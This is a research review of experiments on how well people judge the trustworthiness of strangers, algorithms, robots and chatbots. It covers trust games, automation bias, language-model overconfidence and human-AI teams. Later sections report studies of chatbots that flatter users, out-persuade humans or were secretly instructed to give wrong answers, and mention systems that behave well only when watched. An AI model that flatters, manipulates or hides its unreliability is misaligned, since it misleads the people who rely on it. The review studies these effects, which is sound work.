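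In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, 9 of the 31 trustees (29%) repaid, compared with 79% and 90% in the 2009 studies. Players who expected half of their partners to repay would have been too cynical in the 2009 games and too trusting in this one. The finding that people are too cynical about strangers therefore holds for games in which most strangers behave well. One possible reason so few repaid is that betrayal did little damage, as a cheated player still kept $8 of the original $10.

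Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, varied the payoffs across 24 versions of the game to see what players considered. They changed the player's own risk and, separately, the partner's temptation, defined as the share of the partner's largest possible payoff that the partner would give up by repaying. Partners repaid much less often when temptation was high (a correlation of −0.81 across the versions), while the player's risk made little difference to how often they repaid. The 57 players responded mostly to their own risk (−0.91) and much less to their partner's temptation (−0.41).

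Evans and Krueger hid the payoffs in boxes on the screen for 33 of these players, who could open any box by moving the mouse over it. In 31% of cases, players didn't open all the boxes they needed to work out their partner's temptation, and in 15% they didn't open all those they needed to work out their own risk. In a second experiment, players understood that temptation made repayment less likely but underestimated how much. Evans and Krueger concluded that people trust too much when repayment is unlikely and too little when it is likely.

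Li and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. People in their experiment treated the chance that others would be trustworthy as closer to fifty-fifty than it was. They therefore preferred betting on people to betting on chance when a good outcome was unlikely, and preferred chance when it was likely. A habit like this helps explain how the same people can trust a swindler too much and an honest shopkeeper too little.

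People take the chance of repayment into account more when they are asked to estimate it before deciding whether to trust. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, had 244 people play 24 rounds each. One group estimated the chance of repayment only after making all their decisions, a second estimated it just before each decision, and a third was told the probability. For each extra percentage point in the expected chance of repayment, the odds that a player would trust rose by 0.8% in the first group, 6.3% in the second and 13.5% in the third. All three groups trusted in about 55% of rounds, so thinking about the odds mainly changed which offers people accepted.

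### Telling honest people from dishonest ones

Even if people misjudge how honest strangers are on average, they might still be able to tell which ones are honest. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, tested this with a Dutch television game show. In its final round, two contestants talked to each other and then each secretly chose whether to share a pot of money or grab it. If both shared, they split the pot. If only one grabbed, that person took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The median pot was €1,683, and 43% of contestants shared.

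The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, viewers put the chance of sharing 7 points higher for contestants who went on to share than for those who went on to grab. They correctly expected women, and contestants who volunteered a promise, to share more often, but they underestimated both effects. They could not tell which of the voluntary promises were lies. When the host unexpectedly asked contestants what they were going to do, however, viewers could to some extent tell true answers from false ones.

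Their modest success is typical. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard. Bond and DePaulo found that professionals such as police officers were generally no better, although Belot and colleagues cite a study in which secret service agents and other trained officers did better. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded that people fail to detect lies mainly because liars behave so much like honest people. If so, training people to watch for the right signs can't help much.

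Bond and DePaulo's averages imply that judging whether a statement seems honest barely changes the probability that it is a lie. If 5% of the statements someone hears are lies, then by Bayes' theorem, a statement that seems honest has a 4.4% chance of being a lie, and one that seems dishonest has a 6% chance.

Some studies report that people predict cooperation better than this, but the standard they use can be too easy. Suppose 70% of players cooperate and an observer guesses "cooperate" at random 70% of the time. The observer will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and some researchers have used that figure as the chance rate. An observer who always guesses "cooperate" will be right 70% of the time without watching anybody. Belot and colleagues show that observers in earlier experiments beat the first standard by 8 and 11 percentage points but did not beat the second.

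A 2022 meta-analysis by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues found that people judge trustworthiness from faces with modest accuracy, which is too little to justify trusting a particular person with anything important. The game-show viewers were right to ignore contestants' attractiveness, which was unrelated to whether they shared.

### Whether people are gullible or vigilant

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains why people tend to believe others with truth-default theory, which he set out in 2014. People normally believe what others say, without considering whether it might be false, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from someone else, or a conflict with known facts. Levine argues that this default works well because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. People usually discover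 lies later, from evidence or a confession, and seldom from the liar's manner.

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people can't be very easy to fool. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listening would eventually stop being worthwhile. Sperber and his colleagues concluded that people must have evolved ways of checking both what they hear and who says it. Hugo Mercier developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), claiming that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail and that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

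Mercier's view explains the cynical estimates in the trust game better than Levine's does. It is also fairly consistent with the lie-detection results, because most of those experiments give people little to judge by except a stranger's manner. Outside the laboratory, people can ask what the speaker stands to gain and whether the story fits what they already know. Levine's theory better explains why people recognise more truths than lies, and why a fraud can last for years among people who had no reason to look for one. The two views have more in common than they seem to, since Levine's triggers for suspicion are much the same things that Mercier expects a vigilant person to check.

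Evans and Krueger's findings are harder for Mercier to explain. Their players often overlooked a partner's incentives, even though they could have revealed them by moving the mouse. Vigilance may also fail to protect people who are rightly suspicious, because a person can doubt a stranger and still hand over money. In the trust-game studies that Dunning and colleagues summarise, expectations of repayment explained only 9% of the variation in who trusted, while unease about withholding trust explained 13%.

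People also make different errors when judging others, which averages don't show. Krueger and colleagues note that people often predict what a partner will do by asking what they would do themselves. An early version of *The Right Amount of Trust*, a study of trust and income, found that very trustworthy people tend to expect too much of others and get cheated more often, while untrustworthy people are too pessimistic and miss good opportunities. The later version reports that people with moderate levels of trust earned the most, and that the cost of trusting far too much or too little was comparable to the income lost by not going to college. The study is observational, so income may also affect trust.

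### What small, one-off games leave out

When experimenters asked players why they had handed over money that they didn't expect to get back, the most common answer was "It's only $5." The same people might be far more careful with their savings, and their partners might be less honest if they had more to gain. Contestants on the Dutch game show played for larger sums, and fewer than half of them shared. But the larger sums can't be the only reason, because they were also playing a different game, in which sharing never earned a contestant more than grabbing.

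Krueger and colleagues point out that one-off games also leave out the repeated dealings and assurances people rely on in most serious matters. A lender can start with a small loan, ask for security and check with previous lenders. These precautions make ordinary trust safer than trust in the laboratory games, provided the other party can't escape them. A government, company or AI system with enough power might be able to break its promises and prevent anyone from withdrawing their trust. In the trust games, no partner could do that because the experimenter enforced the rules, and a player could lose at most the original $5 or €7.50.

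Laboratory partners are also ordinary volunteers, often students, so a player who knows that 80% of them repay has good reason to trust the next one. People who compete for power are not a random sample, and there may be no record of how others behaved with the same power. Even a good record of ordinary honesty would not be enough when the stakes are high. Suppose that 80% of people who make a certain promise will keep it, and that a broken promise does 999 times as much harm as a kept one does good. Relying on the promise is then worthwhile only if the chance that it will be kept is above 99.9%. At Bond and DePaulo's average rates, each observer who judges the speaker honest multiplies the odds in the speaker's favour by 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15. Getting from 80% to 99.9% would take 40 independent observers who all judged the speaker honest. Forty people watching the same speech are not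 independent, because a convincing liar can fool all of them.

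## Experiments on how well people judge the reliability of machines

Researchers can measure misplaced trust more exactly in a machine than in a stranger, because they can set how often the machine is right. Even so, the two best-known findings from these experiments seem to contradict each other. People sometimes reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person (algorithm aversion), and sometimes give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation).

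### Aversion after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model forecast the same rankings from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who watched or made forecasts also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

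The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and participants' forecasts by 27, so participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who knew nothing about its record. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the task to ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They also found it when participants chose between the model and another person.

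The five studies had 2,367 participants in total. Of these, 741 watched both forecasters, and 610 of those 741 saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it make forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

Participants in the first study rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale if they had seen no forecasts, and at 2.49 if they had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could have been due to chance.

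The model's forecasts were crude, missing by 22 percentiles, so participants who had expected better were right to lose some confidence in it. Their mistake was to mark the model down for its errors but not themselves for larger ones. Most of those who were equally confident in the model's forecasts and the human ones still chose the human ones. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system falls especially quickly when it fails at a task people consider easy.

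### Appreciation of identical advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice under different labels. Participants made an estimate, received a number that supposedly came either from an algorithm or from other people, and then made a second estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

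If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, is told 163 as advice, and changes the guess to 173, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
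| Guessing a person's weight, with advice from one other participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When another 52 participants could choose their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give 14 points less weight to the algorithm's advice than to other people's.

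Relying more on the algorithm usually improved judgement here. The advice about the man's weight was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was only a pound off. According to Logg and colleagues, people should generally move halfway towards the estimate of even one randomly chosen person, so they should have moved further towards an average of hundreds. Participants therefore trusted the advice too little under both labels, but the "algorithm" label brought them closer to the right level of trust.

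### Why the results differ

Participants in Logg's advice experiments had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas those who turned against the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had seen it make repeated errors. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier study's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. Both papers therefore show people starting with a fairly high opinion of algorithms, and the earlier one shows them lowering it quickly when they see errors.

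Many participants in the aversion studies also had to give up their own forecasts to use the algorithm, while participants in Logg's studies could combine its advice with their own view. When Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another person's, those who would have had to give up their own estimate preferred the algorithm less strongly. People who made forecasts for a living, including some who worked in national security, also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

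Neither finding describes people in general. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, in a range of settings, people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. It also reports that information about the algorithm persuades some people to choose it but doesn't sway many others.

In his survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch concludes that how much people rely on algorithms depends on context, and that they have no fixed tendency to distrust algorithms or defer to them. This conclusion is almost impossible to disprove, so the specific conditions he lists are more useful. People under time pressure are more willing to follow an algorithm because they lose confidence in their own forecasts. Experienced workers resist algorithms more, partly because they expect to be blamed for the algorithms' mistakes. In one experiment, people underused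 both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were, which suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is reluctance to give up control to anyone.

Two of the studies Irlenbusch cites bear directly on how accurately people judge machines. Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. Diecidue and colleagues (2026) found that people can respond too little to changes in the probability that a machine's predictions are right. Someone who responds too little to reliability will trust bad machines too much and good ones too little, much as players in trust games expect too much of tempted partners and too little of untempted ones. Irlenbusch describes most of these studies in only a sentence or two and discloses that he used an AI tool, Google NotebookLM, to find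 and summarise literature, so the individual results are weaker evidence than experiments reported in full.

### Fires, drone strikes and enemy aircraft

An experiment with a staged fire suggests that seeing a machine make mistakes doesn't always correct people's overtrust in it. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. A few minutes later the researchers released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they didn't know. They could have left by the door they had come in through, but all 26 followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave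 the way they had come.

The volunteers may have concluded that a robot can be bad at finding meeting rooms and still be good at evacuations, which isn't absurd if they assumed it was built for emergencies. The lack of time to think in a smoky building may also have influenced them, and the time-pressure result in Irlenbusch's survey is consistent with this.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) gave more than 500 people control of a simulated armed drone in two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile. After they decided, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58% of the time in the first experiment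 and 67% in the second. Their choices were right about 70% of the time before the advice but only about half the time after it.

Someone who is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice should switch to a conflicting opinion only if the adviser is right more than 70% of the time. The participants who switched therefore acted as if the robot were more accurate than they were, without evidence that it was. Nobody told them that the advice was random, and they had no results to learn from, so the experiment shows how much people may trust a machine before it has any record, not that they ignore a bad one. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that in many settings AI systems will need to estimate how much their users overtrust them and counteract it.

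Another possible remedy is to teach people more about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied how knowledge of AI affects automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

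Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so their experiment can't establish whether learning about AI moves a person along that curve. If it does, a short course could turn a sceptical operator into an overconfident one.

Simulations like these can show that an error is possible and which conditions make it more likely, but not how often it would happen in a real emergency or war. Volunteers know that a university won't expose them to a dangerous fire, and they may follow a robot because they assume the experimenter wants them to. Players of a drone simulation kill nobody and face no inquiry afterwards. Most participants were students or members of the public, while real operators have training, colleagues and rules of engagement. These differences could make errors more or less common in practice,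 since an officer who fears blame may check the machine more carefully or may follow it to avoid being held responsible.

Even two kinds of simulation can produce different results. Robinette's group had found that a robot's mistakes made people less willing to follow it in online versions of the evacuation, where they moved through a virtual building. Online experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how people act in a smoky corridor.

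### Judging what a language model knows

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, and their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered short-answer questions. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

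Steyvers and colleagues also looked at the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could. So the models contained some of the information users needed, but their ordinary prose didn't convey it.

People also have to guess how a model will do on questions they haven't asked yet. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether an answer to one question was right and said how this changed their expectations for another question. Their guesses followed patterns consistent enough for a computer model to predict. But language models don't always fail where people expect. A person who solves a hard physics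 problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a language model that solves the same problem may still get the arithmetic wrong.

The researchers then tested several models, including GPT-4, on the questions for which people would have chosen to use them. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on those questions than weaker ones. A weak model makes obvious errors, so cautious people seldom use it for anything important. But when people see a strong model do well on some tasks, they then rely on it for others where it fails. Under the threshold rule, people should rely on a model only in the safest cases as the stakes rise, but they can do this only if they can tell which cases are safest.

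In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested how people respond to wrong answers that they could catch themselves. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without access when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed about 93% of its correct answers and about 80% of its incorrect ones. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

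The researchers planted the errors, so this study provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT is wrong. Users who know from experience that a chatbot is nearly always right on simple puzzles have some reason not to check it, and the chatbot in the experiment was unusually bad. But 80% is close to 93%, so people could barely tell good answers from bad ones, even on puzzles that many could have solved alone. The always-wrong adviser that Jones and colleagues tested also kept much of its influence when participants received no feedback.

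People don't always stop trusting a machine after seeing it make errors, although the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues might suggest that they would. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (false but plausible answers). When asked how these had affected their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. About one in nine said that they adjust their trust to what is at stake. These answers are self-reported, and some people who reported a large loss of trust seem to have lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. People's statements can also differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human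 ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

Newer models have overtaken all those that Steyvers and Vafa and their colleagues named, so their findings on how accurate models are have dated faster than their findings on how people judge them. A more accurate model would shrink people's overestimate of its accuracy if their expectations stayed the same, but those expectations may rise, since people who see fewer errors have less reason to doubt. Chatbots can also flatter or persuade users, which is a separate problem.

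### When a person and a machine decide together

Organisations often keep a person in charge of an AI system in the hope that the person will catch its mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how well the person separates good advice from bad. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. Its user follows a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. On a two-way question, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so together they are right with probability

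pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

This is higher than p, the system's accuracy on its own, only if

(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overruling it. If the system is right 90% of the time, the user has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, the ratio has to exceed 99. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected about 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones, a ratio of just under 3. Users like that would improve on a system working alone only if it were right less than about 74% of the time.

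In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teams outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, but fell short of it when that was the AI. They did better at creating content than at making decisions.

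Nearly all of those experiments used systems older than today's language models. Two studies in Irlenbusch's survey add detail without reversing the overall finding. Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that teams of people and AI could beat the AI alone when the AI chose which tasks to hand to people. When people chose what to hand to the AI, they struggled, because they couldn't tell which tasks were hard for them. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people improved on an algorithm's loan evaluations when they successfully corrected its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to question it with. An overseer who sees only the system's output doesn't have that information.

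### Explanations and displays of confidence

Many proposed remedies raise or lower trust in general without helping people tell good advice from bad. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies of an early remedy for people's reluctance to use algorithms. Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to use it. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control more than they wanted to correct particular errors. The remedy works well if the algorithm is known to be better than its users, but it would make them just as willing to use a bad one.

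Explanations have a similar weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Irlenbusch cites two studies with different results. In one, on film reviews, highlighting the words the system had used could lower people's trust because its logic looked odd to them. In the other, explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants didn't make people more willing to accept it.

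An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones when it makes the answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people given advice on mazes relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves. Similarly, a doctor can check a highlighted fracture on an X-ray, but can't easily check a list of the factors behind a predicted risk of death.

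Telling users how sure the system is of each answer should help more, since it gives them a reason to treat answers differently. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations so that the wording reflected the models' internal confidence in their answers. People then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit of displaying confidence depends on that confidence being accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. The system described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. In eight puzzles it was highly confident when right or slightly confident when wrong. In seven it was highly confident when wrong or slightly confident when right, and in the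 other five it was moderately confident.

| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, relative to correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

In the last two rows, a value of 1 would mean that both responses were equally common. Misleading confidence led people to accept wrong advice more often when it sounded sure, but it hurt them even more by leading them to ignore right advice that sounded unsure. Participants let confidence guide them even though, across all 20 puzzles, it was almost useless for judging the advice, because it was misleading nearly as often as it was accurate.

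The 20-point gain is probably close to the most such a display could achieve. A real system with well-calibrated confidence scores will still be wrong on a fifth of the answers it rates at 80%, and its users can't tell which ones. Fregosi and colleagues also showed everyone the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that exaggerating a system's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. This is plausible where people give good advice too little weight, as they did in Logg's experiments. But exaggeration also makes people trust the system more when it is wrong, and a company that wants its product used has a motive to overdo it.

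### Stated limitations and answering first

A developer can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the British public and an image classifier that detects skin cancer. Each participant judged 15 predictions, each shown with a score for how likely the mark was to be melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw examples of unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

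Only this warning made a reliable difference to how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the classifier's performance, and it did so on only some measures. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of performance. The group given the warning differed from the group given no examples on three measures for ratings of trust and on four for estimates of accuracy. The warning had no lasting effect on ratings of the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for people's general willingness to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

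These comparisons measure how much participants trusted the predictions. They don't show that warned participants got better at spotting which predictions were wrong, which is what a patient would need. Participants also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but this is weak evidence against learning from experience, because they never found out which predictions were correct. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings and about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance. But performance itself differed between the sets, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. The 31% figure therefore overstates how much people noticed the differences in performance.

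Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's has better support as a way to reduce overtrust. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, making them wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. They helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants liked them less. This dislike counts against using them in commercial products, whose makers would have to accept a less pleasant tool in exchange for better decisions.

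Answering before seeing the advice gives people something to compare it with, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. Holbrook's participants also decided before hearing from the robot, and they still reversed most of the decisions it contradicted. They had only glimpsed a picture and couldn't check who was right. Answering first can also make people trust advice too little, because they tend to stick to answers they have already given. In Logg's experiments, for example, participants moved less than halfway towards an almost perfect estimate.

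## Experiments with machines that flatter, persuade or deceive

People can judge how reliable a chatbot is by checking a sample of its answers. Honesty is harder to check, because a chatbot built to mislead people on one subject can answer correctly on every other. Users with no other evidence may judge a chatbot as they judge strangers, by whether it sounds fluent, warm and willing to admit doubts. A language model can sound this way on request, whatever its maker's intentions.

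A cue is evidence of honesty only if honest systems show it more often than dishonest ones:

odds of honesty after the cue = odds before × P(cue | honest) / P(cue | dishonest)

Suppose a user believes that nine in ten chatbots are honest, or odds of 9 to 1. If 90% of honest chatbots and 90% of dishonest ones sound warm, a warm tone leaves those odds unchanged, just as clean test results are no evidence about a system that behaves well only when watched. If dishonest makers work harder at charm, so that 90% of their chatbots sound warm but only 60% of honest ones do, the odds that a warm chatbot is honest fall to 6 to 1. A user who trusts a chatbot more because it is friendly is then making a mistake, since its friendliness is a reason to trust it less.

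Apparent candour can mislead in a similar way. Irlenbusch describes a large field experiment (Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, 2022) in which consent notices that gave people more information and control led them to allow more use of their data. People may have understood the consequences better, or the look of the notices may have reassured them.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users and praise them too much. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers encourage it by training models to please users in the moment, since users like to hear that they are right.

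Cheng and colleagues first measured how common flattery is in 11 language models. They gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Random answers would have produced about the same figure, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. In response to ordinary requests for advice, the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did, which is better evidence of a bias towards agreement.

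The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts about a dispute, and read a reply that either backed or blamed them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI system. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

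| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval (seven-point scales) | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

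People rated the flattering adviser's replies 9 to 15% higher for quality across the three experiments. In the experiment on tone and in the live chat, they also reported 6 to 8% more performance trust and 6 to 9% more moral trust in it, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, the flattering adviser earned this extra trust with a view that the forum's members had rejected.

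A friendly tone mattered much less than agreement, and had no reliable effect on how far people felt in the right or whether they wanted to make amends. Participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much when they thought it was an AI system. Many described the flattering system as objective or fair. The earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical system.

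No participant talked to a neutral adviser, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, nobody knew who had really been at fault, and the critical chatbot was instructed to always treat the user's actions as unjustified. Some users who seemed to judge themselves better than the flattered group may therefore have been wrongly blamed. This makes the imagined disputes better evidence that flattery leads people into error, though the live chat does show that a machine's verdict can affect how people see their own lives. Outside the laboratory, people who believe a flattering verdict may never discover the mistake, because someone who decides not to apologise doesn't find out how the other person would have responded.

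### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are better than skilled human persuaders at changing people's minds. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral subject.

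| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

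The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply, not from special insight into the listener. The experiment also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

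In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen human canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion shows misplaced trust only if the claims were false or believing them did harm, so these results don't prove that people trusted the AI too much. Giving 21 pence more to a children's charity after learning what it does is not a mistake, and many policy questions have no answer that a researcher could mark as correct. The effects also faded. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months researchers could detect no effect on donations.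 But people who use a chatbot every day may hear the same case many times, and the experiments don't show what effect repetition would have.

### Whether people notice false claims and hidden motives

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' statements for accuracy and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' suspicion was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion (0.05²). Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

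Mistakes by the automated checker would weaken that correlation, so people may be a little more perceptive than it implies. The result also concerns accuracy more than honesty, because the models were instructed to inform people, and a model can make a false claim without trying to deceive.

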